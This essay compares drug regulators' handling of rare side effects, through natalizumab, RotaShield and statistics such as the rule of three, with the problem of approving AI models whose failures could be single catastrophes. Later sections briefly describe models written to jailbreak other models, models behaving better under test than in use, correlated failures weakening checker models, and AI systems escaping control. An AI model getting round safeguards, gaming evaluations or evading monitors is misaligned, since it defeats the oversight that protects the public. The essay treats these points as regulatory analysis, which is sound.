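# Rare drug side effects and single AI catastrophes: which rules for acceptable risk apply?

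## Why does drug regulation approve medicines that will seriously harm some patients?

Drug-style approval of artificial intelligence (AI) would require companies to convince an independent regulator before releasing a new AI model, as drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose early research underlies much of modern AI, argued for this on a podcast in October 2026. He said that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to satisfy the FDA, and that a process like that "seems like the very least we should have for AI", as Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported.

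There are two versions of Hinton's standard. In Entrepreneur's account of the podcast, companies would have to prove that their products are safe. In a later Guardian interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm". The Guardian version is much closer to what the FDA does. No drug regulator requires proof that a medicine will harm nobody, and regulators quite often approve medicines that they expect to kill or disable a few of the people who take them. Financial Express notes that lawmakers and regulators would have to settle the exact rules for AI.

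Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a virus. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop in time. Hinton told Fortune that people misusing AI is "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". At the extreme, either could cause a single catastrophe with no second attempt, whereas drug regulators built their method around harms that occur one patient at a time. Whether that method can also apply to such a catastrophe depends on how it works.

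### From the first trial to the regulator's decision

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies, then asks for permission to test the drug in people. Human trials before approval have three phases. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, to find a dose that people can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. In phase 3, they randomly assign several hundred to several thousand patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The comparison matters for safety as much as for benefit, because sick people have strokes and infections anyway, and researchers need a similar group without the drug to see how many more occur with it.

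Throughout the trials, doctors report serious adverse events. These are harmful events that occur after a patient takes a medicine and result in death, danger to life, hospital care, lasting disability or a birth defect. They are reported whether or not the medicine caused them, because a doctor seeing one patient often can't tell whether the drug or the disease was responsible. People who can compare many patients then assess the cause.

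Side effects then go into standard frequency bands. In European product information a side effect is:

- very common if it affects at least 1 user in 10;
- common from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10;
- uncommon from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100;
- rare from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000;
- very rare below 1 in 10,000.

The bands describe frequency only. A rare side effect may be a rash or a death.

Once the trial results are in, the regulator's own doctors and statisticians make a benefit-risk assessment, judging whether the medicine's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for the patients who will take it. They consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how large and certain the benefit is, what harms the trials showed, and whether those harms can be made less likely. They have no general limit on deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal reaction would probably prevent approval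 of a hay fever tablet, but it would be a minor concern for a drug that treats advanced pancreatic cancer.

The regulator also has options besides approving or rejecting a drug outright. It can approve the drug for a narrower group of patients than the company wanted and specify that group in the label, the official statement of a medicine's uses, doses and risks. In the United States, the most serious risks go in a boxed warning. If a warning seems inadequate, the regulator can restrict distribution to registered doctors, pharmacies and patients. It can also require more studies after approval, and suspend or withdraw the approval later.

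### How many people take the drug before approval

Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States have agreed on how many people should have taken a long-term drug before it is approved. Their ICH E1 guideline, published by the European Medicines Agency as *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs taken for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that do not threaten life. The regulators expect about 1,500 people in total to have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. They consider 300 to 600 patients usually adequate for six months of treatment, and 100 acceptable for a year.

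The six-month group should be large enough to show whether the more frequent side effects grow or fade with time, and to catch delayed ones that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. The one-year group is a check for serious harms that appear late. If none of its 100 patients has a serious event in the year, the regulators take this as reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%. If the rate were 3%, the chance that all 100 patients would escape would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

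Serious harm to three in a hundred patients would be alarming for a drug that treats a chronic but mild complaint. Because trials of this size can show so little, under E1 regulators do not expect a company to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 before approval. These include all "rare" and "very rare" side effects, which regulators rely on surveillance after approval to find.

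E1 is a convention among regulators, and the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) states that the guideline does not bind the agency. A company may need to test more people than E1 recommends if the benefit is small or uncertain, or if only a fraction of those who take the drug will benefit, as when healthy people take a drug for prevention. It will also need more long-term data if similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm and the frequency of that harm has to be measured. Fewer people may be enough if the disease is rare. So the amount of safety evidence required depends on what patients stand to gain and whether there is a particular harm to look for.

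### Natalizumab: a drug that came back with a known fatal risk

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a disease in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres. In its relapsing form, patients have episodes of symptoms such as weakness or loss of vision, recover partly or fully, and may become disabled over the years. Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec sells as Tysabri, is an antibody that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. It stops immune cells from passing from the blood into inflamed tissue.

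The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, an account by Jones and Katz from inside the FDA's neurology division, describes five phase 3 studies with about 4,000 patients. By then, about 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more, eleven times the number in E1. Natalizumab alone cut the risk of relapse by 66% compared with placebo, and by 54% when patients added it to interferon, an older MS drug. Because these results covered only one year, the FDA used its accelerated procedure, which required Biogen Idec to show later that the benefit lasted for two.

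The harm appeared among patients in those follow-up studies. *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, an FDA public advisory of 28 February 2005, reported one confirmed, fatal case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection, and one further case. JC virus, which causes PML, infects most people in childhood and is normally harmless, but it can destroy brain tissue in people with weakened immunity, and doctors had no effective treatment. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years, together with interferon. Biogen Idec voluntarily suspended sales and stopped giving the drug in trials three months after its approval. A third case was soon discovered in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, who had died after eight doses.

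Nobody had seen a case of PML in the trials before approval, which is not surprising. If each of the 1,100 long-treated patients had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of seeing no case among them would still have been about one in three.

To decide whether the drug could return, the FDA needed to know how many more infections had gone undetected. Independent specialists, with laboratory work by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), followed up people who had taken natalizumab in trials for MS, Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis. The NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) reports that 3,116 patients had an examination and a brain scan. Doctors referred 44 of them to an expert panel as possible cases, and the panel confirmed none beyond the three already known. Three cases in about 3,000 patients gave an estimated risk of roughly 1 in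 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment. With so few cases, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000 by the usual calculation, and the panel's chairman warned that the risk of longer treatment was unknown.

In March 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously for the drug's return, and the agency agreed on 5 June. According to FDAnews (2006), Steven Galson, the director of the FDA's drug centre, called it a "judgment call" that the benefits outweighed a 1 in 1,000 chance of PML, given how disabling MS is, and Russell Katz of the neurology division said there "will be deaths".

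The decision on natalizumab meant weighing fewer multiple sclerosis relapses against the risk of PML, a brain infection. In the two-year trial summarised in *Personalized Use of Disease-Modifying Therapies in Multiple Sclerosis*, patients had 0.26 relapses a year on natalizumab and 0.81 on placebo. Roughly, treating 1,000 patients for eighteen months would prevent about 820 relapses and cause one case of PML. No formula establishes how many prevented relapses would justify one such infection. The comparison with placebo also slightly overstates the drug's benefit, because many patients could have taken another MS treatment, although California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that natalizumab was about twice as effective as the alternatives at preventing relapses.

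The FDA dealt with that objection through the label. In the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the agency explained that the drug was for patients whom other treatments had not helped enough, or who could not tolerate them. They were to take it alone, without other drugs that act on the immune system. It also came with a boxed warning and a restricted distribution programme called TOUCH, which worked as follows:

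- Every patient, prescriber, infusion centre and supplying pharmacy had to enrol.
- The patient had to discuss the risks with a doctor and agree to the programme's terms, and had a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from a worsening of MS.
- Before each infusion, staff went through a checklist with the patient. A "yes" to any question stopped the infusion until the prescriber gave specific permission.
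- If the completed checklist did not come back, the company (with some allowances) sent no more of the drug for that patient.
- Doctors examined the patient after three months, after six, and every six months from then on, and the prescriber had to renew the authorisation every six months.

These measures were meant to catch PML early and count the cases, but they could not prevent it. Because every patient was on a register, the FDA knew how many people were taking the drug and how many developed PML, and it could revise the label as the figures changed.

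The estimated risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) from natalizumab later rose considerably. By January 2012 doctors had reported 201 cases among approximately 96,582 patients worldwide, or about 2 per 1,000, according to the FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012). The agency had also identified which patients were at higher risk. Patients with antibodies to JC virus, more than two years of treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system had a risk of 11 per 1,000. Patients with only the first two factors had a risk of 4 per 1,000. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives a later worldwide figure of 4.08 per 1,000 and a survival rate of 70% to 75% among patients with PML, which implies roughly one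 death for every 1,000 people treated.

The risk that followed was therefore about four times the 2006 estimate, mainly because that estimate was based on people who had taken the drug for a year and a half. The FDA still held in 2011 that the benefits outweighed the risks, and natalizumab stayed on sale. Jones and Katz closed their summary of the TOUCH restrictions with the question "Does it really help?" *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* objects that doctors did not have to send antibody results to the company or tell the patient, so the programme could miss the people at highest risk.

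### What made the risk acceptable

The patients who risked dying of PML were the same ones natalizumab was helping. Each had a disabling disease, had usually tried another treatment first, and could refuse. A patient who gets PML does not benefit overall, and the relapses that other patients avoid do not compensate for that. Approval is justified because, when they choose, all patients face the same gamble and have reason to think it a good one. The 2012 findings mattered so much because a patient with all three risk factors faced a far worse gamble than the average patient, and could now know it. Hinton's phrase "more good than harm" omits who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. The FDA weighs good and harm within one group of patients, whereas a bystander whom somebody injures with the help of an AI model has not agreed to anything.

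The officials could also estimate how often the harm would occur. PML strikes patients separately, so its rate can be measured once enough patients have taken the drug, and Galson could weigh a risk of 1 in 1,000 against the damage that MS does. He could not have made that comparison in February 2005, when there were two cases and no one knew how many more would follow, and the drug stayed off the market until someone had counted them. The first estimate could be inexact as long as it was good enough to start with and the FDA had a way to correct it, though the correction depended on a couple of hundred people falling ill.

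The decision could also be reversed. Sales stopped within days of the first reports of the infections reaching the FDA, before the agency knew whether natalizumab had caused them. This left MS patients without an effective drug for about fifteen months, and it came too late for those who already had PML. For everyone else, exposure ended when the infusions did, and doctors then had a year to examine 3,000 people and assess the risk.

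## How are harms too rare for trials found after approval?

Natalizumab's trials before approval were larger than most, but they gave no sign of a brain infection that later turned out to affect at least 1 patient in 1,000. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted how many people had taken each of 200 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines that treat rare diseases. A British count from the late 1980s found a median of 1,480, so trials had grown very little in twenty years.

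### What a trial with no cases can rule out

Suppose that n patients take a drug and none of them has a particular harm, such as liver failure. If each patient's true risk is p, and one patient's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

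- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died, and stated that it applies to groups of more than 30 patients.

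A trial of 1,500 patients, the total in the E1 guideline, can rule out only risks above 1 in 500 if no patient has the side effect. With 438 patients, the limit is about 1 in 146.

The same formula gives the number of patients needed to find a harm. If a harm affects 1 patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives a similar range, 30,000 to 50,000.

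3/n is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower or zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that using it as an estimate, and then combining several such estimates, compounds the pessimism. But the limit can also be too high to be reassuring. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) describe 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months each, or 3,000 patient-years in total. If none has liver failure, the upper limit is 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. The ordinary rate in their example is 1 per 100,000 patient-years, so the drug could still be raising the risk almost a hundredfold.

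A single case is weak evidence that a drug caused an illness, unless the illness is almost unknown in people who do not take the drug. For most illnesses, researchers have to show that there are more cases with the drug than without it, which takes many more patients. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that if an illness affects 1 person in 5,000, a trial needs about 5,300 people in each group to detect a tenfold increase and about 118,000 in each group to detect a doubling. No company runs a trial of that size before approval, so regulators look for these harms among the people who take the drug once it is on sale.

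### Reports from doctors and patients

The oldest method is spontaneous reporting. Doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has done harm can report it without proof, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. Regulators often can't calculate how common a harm is from these reports alone. They may know how many people reported liver failure after taking a drug, for example, but not how many took it or how many had liver failure and didn't report it.

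Disproportionality analysis gets round the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. If a drug does not cause liver failure, then liver failure should make up about the same share of its reports as it does of the reports for other drugs. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Liver failure | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
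| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 400) ÷ (1,000 / 200,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

If the new drug had no link to liver failure, about 2 of its 400 reports would concern liver failure, but 12 do. A common rule treats a drug-event pair as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 50. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, applies all three thresholds and corrects for the number of pairs it tests, since some will look suspicious by chance.

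Three liver failures among 100 reports would also give a PRR of 6, but on much weaker evidence. Many regulators therefore look at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is about 3.4 for the table above and just under 2 for these 100 reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic. A low threshold produces more false signals than staff can investigate, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real harms.

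A signal is only a reason to read the individual reports and look for better data. A PRR of 6 does not mean the drug multiplies the risk by six. Newspaper coverage of liver failure can prompt doctors to report it, and thousands of liver failure reports for a different drug can raise the proportion in the comparison group until the new drug looks normal. Nobody can work out how common the harm is from the reports either, and Hammad and colleagues note that regulators advise companies against using reporting rates to do so.

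### Searching health records

In active surveillance, researchers look for harms without waiting for someone to suspect one. They use the records of a health insurer or a group of hospitals to identify everyone who received the drug, count the illnesses that followed, and compare the rate with the rate among similar people who did not receive it. The records show how many people took the drug, and they include cases that no doctor thought to report. Duijnhoven and colleagues describe two such projects, the FDA's Sentinel Initiative and the European EU-ADR, in which researchers search anonymised records for illnesses that are unusually common among users of a medicine.

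Studies of patient records can mislead because doctors chose who got the drug instead of assigning it at random. Patients with advanced diabetes are more likely to receive insulin and also more likely to have a heart attack, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks even if it doesn't. Researchers can adjust only for differences between patients that the records contain. Very rare harms are also hard to study this way because even a large insurer may have only a handful of cases.

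### RotaShield: fifteen reports that looked like chance

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the late 1990s it hospitalised about 50,000 children and killed about 20 in the United States each year, and it killed an estimated 600,000 a year worldwide. The first rotavirus vaccine on the US market, Wyeth's RotaShield, was licensed on 31 August 1998.

In the trials, 5 of 10,054 infants who received RotaShield or a similar candidate vaccine developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. Those rates are roughly five and two per 10,000, and with so few cases the difference could easily have been due to chance. Wyeth listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for surveillance.

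The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) describes the 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield that VAERS had received by 7 July 1999. All 15 infants recovered, though eight needed surgery. CDC then calculated how many cases to expect if the vaccine were harmless. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and intussusception normally affects 51 infants per 100,000 each year, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases within a week of vaccination (1.5 million × 1/52 × 51/100,000). Of the infants vaccinated before June, 11 had fallen ill within a week, which appeared to be no more than chance would produce.

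CDC was worried anyway, because the expected 15 included all cases, while the 11 included only reported ones. Twelve of the 15 infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, although parents and doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that occurs soon after vaccination.

Health records added a little evidence. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, but the rate after vaccination was based on a single infant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's health department found a similar rate, 292, also based on very few cases.

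None of this was proof, and CDC did not claim it was, but the agency recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. The delay would do little harm, since the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, and better data would arrive in the meantime. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, two larger investigations then showed that the risk rose 20 to 30 times in the two weeks after the first dose, or one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a final estimate of between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, less than fourteen months after the licence. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* records 101 confirmed cases by then.

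An excess risk of 1 in 10,000 was probably worth accepting for an infant in a country where rotavirus was a leading cause of death. In the United States, doctors believed they could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids, and the advisers withdrew their recommendation partly for that reason.

The two vaccines that replaced RotaShield each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants, as *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* confirms. In Merck's trial of its vaccine, RotaTeq, half of the roughly 70,000 infants received a placebo, and staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, according to Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. A monitoring board tracked the number of cases in each group and could stop the trial if the vaccine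 group passed a preset limit. In Merck's simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's risk had an 85% to 91% chance of passing the limit, and a harmless one had a 6% chance.

Even so, Merck expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants. The vaccine would pass if the final confidence interval ruled out a more than tenfold increase in risk. With eight cases, no more than four could be in the vaccine group.

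RotaTeq and its competitor, Rotarix, both passed their trials. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that studies in several countries after licensing found about 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 vaccinated infants. Among the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial, this would have meant two extra cases at most. Merck had designed the trial to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, and it did. The smaller risk was found only after millions of infants had been vaccinated. Health services kept using both vaccines.

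### Common illnesses can hide a larger harm

Intussusception in a three-month-old is unusual enough for a doctor to wonder about the cause, but a heart attack in a 65-year-old is not. Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, after about five years on the market, when a long placebo-controlled trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had been seeing patients on the drug with these conditions all along, but no individual case gave them reason to suspect it.

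A single trial would need about 60,000 patients to reliably detect the increase in heart attacks found with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. A 2007 analysis that pooled many trials, which Duijnhoven and colleagues use as their example, found about 36 heart attacks per 10,000 patients in the comparison groups and odds 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone. That is about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients, on top of the 36 that would have happened anyway, and roughly ten times RotaShield's excess of one or two.

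European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, and the FDA restricted its use. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the reported increase in heart attacks. So after the drug had been on sale for more than a decade and several million patients had taken it, specialists still disagreed about whether it caused heart attacks.

Spontaneous reports are of little use here, because people rarely report an illness that doesn't surprise them. Health records are better, but unrecorded differences between patients could explain a risk 1.43 times as high. In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, an unnamed industry scientist said that a widely used drug could cause tens of thousands of deaths a year by killing one patient in several thousand, and that the trials companies routinely submit would never detect it.

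### How many people are harmed before anyone knows

Suppose regulators need k reports before they act, and doctors report a share s of cases. Then k/s people have been harmed by the time regulators have enough reports. If the drug harms a fraction r of the people who take it, k/(s × r) people have taken it by then.

RotaShield gives a rough estimate of s. If each infant received two doses on average, 1.5 million doses would mean 750,000 infants and between 75 and 150 extra cases. About 29 more would occur by chance in the two weeks after each dose. VAERS received 13 reports of illness in those two weeks, or between 7% and 13% of the total. The average number of doses is a guess, so s could be some way outside that range, but one in ten is a reasonable working figure.

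| Reports needed | Share reported | People harmed first | People who take the drug first, if it harms 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 30 | 300,000 |
| 15 | 10% | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 15 | 1% | 1,500 | 15 million |

The number of people harmed before a signal appears does not depend on how rare the harm is. A harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many patients to reveal, and usually more time, but the same number of them suffer it first. Regulators accept this harm in advance whenever they approve a drug, since some patients have to be among the first 30 or 150 affected. The table also leaves out the delay between starting a drug and falling ill. If an illness takes two years to develop, as the brain infection often did with natalizumab, patients continue to start the drug during those two years, and some of them will fall ill after the signal.

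### What the method needs

These methods need repeated events, so regulators learn about a drug by letting the harm happen several times. A PRR calculated from one report is almost meaningless, and a rate calculated from one case has a very wide confidence interval, like Kaiser's, which ran from a slight benefit to a fiftyfold risk.

The rule of three also requires patients' outcomes to be independent, because it multiplies one patient's chance of escaping harm by the next patient's. They would not be independent if all 1,500 patients in a trial took pills from one factory batch, and contamination of that batch would poison everyone who took it. If no one were poisoned, the trial would show only that one batch was clean, so its sample size for contamination would be one rather than 1,500.

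To find a rare harm after approval, someone has to notice the event and connect it with the product, which took years with rofecoxib. The same difficulty arises in AI incident reporting, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests learning from the FDA's database of adverse events.

Finally, a regulator needs both time to act between the first cases and most of the harm, and the ability to use that time. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's power falls sharply once a product is on the market, and Duijnhoven and colleagues cite a US review that found companies were often slow to start or finish required post-approval studies. With RotaShield, CDC had time to act and did so in July 1999. The vaccine harmed infants one at a time, mostly within two weeks of a dose, so infants who had not yet had a first dose when CDC acted were never at risk from it.

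## Why does counting harm per patient fail when one event can harm millions?

Suppose a million people take a drug, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it, independently of the others. Now suppose a new AI model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, perhaps because someone uses it to make a virus. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases.

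With the drug, something close to ten deaths would actually happen. With the AI model it never could, because the disaster would kill either nobody or a million people. The standard deviation measures how far the actual number typically is from the average. For N people who each face a probability p of death, it is:

- √(N × p × (1 − p)) if the risks are independent, which gives about 3 deaths;
- N × √(p × (1 − p)) if a single event kills everybody, which gives about 3,200 deaths.

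| | A million separate risks | One shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 3,200 |
| Chance of no deaths | about 1 in 22,000 | 99,999 in 100,000 |
| Chance of more than 30 deaths | less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The drug would kill between 4 and 17 people about 97% of the time. If its true risk were ten times the estimate, there would be about 100 deaths, and a regulator counting them would notice. With the same error in the estimated chance of the AI disaster, there would still be no deaths to count 99.99% of the time.

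### A clean record is weak evidence

Suppose the AI disaster had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. By the rule of three, a century without one would rule out only yearly risks above 3%, which is 3,000 times the true figure. Ruling out risks above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 years without a disaster. For a drug, it would take 300,000 patients without the side effect, and a popular drug can reach that many patients within months.

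*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's method, which it calls approval regulation, could work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The method works for drugs partly because regulators usually know which harms to look for and can detect them, and because trials tend to produce enough cases for large-sample statistics to apply. The paper's main example is liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades learning how to measure the damage and what it leads to.

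An earlier draft by one of the two, Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the requirement into a formula that insurers use. The total harm by time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. In the simplest version, the expected total is the average number of events multiplied by the average cost. Doctors can find liver damage by blood test or scan, count the cases, and look up how many patients recovered, needed a transplant or died. Nobody has a count or a typical cost for AI catastrophes, because N(t) is still zero.

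Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI may be harder still, because the list itself is incomplete. Companies look for dangerous behaviour by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, and point out that testers mostly try what they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

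These objections are strongest against the statistical half of the FDA's method. A regulator could still require tests and block a release without knowing the rate of harm, but it would have to base its decision on something other than measured frequency. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but that regulators might overcome both through experience, as the FDA did over most of a century.

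### When there is no second trial

The FDA's powers grew by trial and error. A 1906 US law let officials remove a dangerous drug from sale but not block it beforehand. In 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, Congress required drugs to be reviewed before sale. In 1962, it added a requirement to prove effectiveness.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that learning from past cases is useless against an existential risk, which he defined as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", he wrote, so people have to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before the first one occurs.

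The argument is hard to dispute for extinction, but most catastrophes are not existential. Bostrom himself lists Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster, influenza epidemics and both world wars among the disasters that people have learned from. A disaster that killed a million people would belong on that list, because the survivors could investigate it, change the rules and try again.

In an AI disaster of that size, too many people would be harmed before regulators learned anything from it. With RotaShield, roughly 150 infants had probably fallen ill by the time regulators had 15 reports. If a single event kills a million people, the first report comes after a million deaths. A regulator that waited for three reports, as the usual rule for drug signals requires, would not act until three million people had died.

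People also may not be able to act on what they learn from a catastrophe. CDC could end the use of RotaShield by telling doctors to stop giving it, but nobody can recall a virus that is spreading from person to person, or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this problem with their own proposal to build up regulation step by step. They say the most severe harms might leave a situation that is hard to escape, and so may need strict rules from the start.

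Bostrom concedes that small meteors hit the Earth often enough to help scientists estimate how often a species-destroying one would, but he says that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Theory can sometimes help too. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time because a decision has to rest on what people know when they make it. Physicists could settle the question by calculation, without exploding a bomb. AI developers have no comparably precise theory for predicting what a new model will do.

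### Copies of one model can fail together

The million patients in the opening example have different bodies, and one patient's allergic reaction doesn't make the next patient more likely to have one. But copies of an AI model all run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. If the weights contain a flaw, every copy has it.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, when one fault makes many supposedly separate units fail together. It can be important even when it accounts for very little of the average harm. Suppose that separate errors account for 9.9 of the ten expected deaths, and a flaw shared by every copy accounts for the other 0.1. The flaw would then have a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all million people. It would raise the standard deviation from about 3 deaths to about 316, yet the record would nearly always show about ten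 deaths and give analysts no sign of the flaw.

Testing an AI model has the same weakness as a drug trial in which all the pills came from one factory batch. A company can send the model a million test questions and get a good estimate of how often it makes separate mistakes. But for a flaw that appears only in circumstances the testers didn't create, those questions count as a single test because they all went to the same set of weights.

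Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 in a million. If the models are closely related and the checker also misses a tenth of the dangerous requests that the first model misses, both will miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

Models from different companies may even share flaws. Carpenter describes work by Chao and colleagues (2023), who had one language model write prompts to get round the safeguards of another. It often succeeded in fewer than twenty attempts, and the method worked on models from several developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Those models are now old, and the experiment concerned forbidden answers, which are far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, the result is a reason not to assume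 that two companies' models would fail independently.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the nineteenth-century potato famine as a biological example. When farmers all grow the same crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had become more dependent on one another, but the economic data since the 1980s looked unusually stable, which misled people who relied on it.

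Sharing weights also has an advantage, which the potato comparison leaves out. A company that finds a flaw can correct every copy on its own servers at once, whereas a drug company can't change tablets that patients have already swallowed. This helps only if someone finds the flaw before it causes a disaster, and it doesn't help with copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

### Small risks add up, and the unit can hide them

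Suppose each release of a new frontier model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n, which is 9.5% for 100 releases and 63% for 1,000. A regulator who judged each release separately could reasonably approve all of them because 0.1% is small.

How small the risk looks depends heavily on what a company divides it by. Suppose that 500 million people use each release, that each of them sends it 1,000 queries, and that the whole industry makes ten such releases a year:

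| Unit | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One query | 1 in 500 trillion |
| One user | 1 in 500 billion |
| One release | 1 in 1,000 |
| One year | about 1 in 100 |
| Ten years | 9.5%, or about 1 in 10 |

All five rows describe the same risk. Drug risk is naturally counted per patient, because patients are the ones who may be harmed and each extra patient adds about the same expected harm. The risk of an AI catastrophe may depend little on the number of users. One person who wants to make a virus needs only a few queries, and if everyone else doubled their use of the model, the risk per query would halve without anyone being safer.

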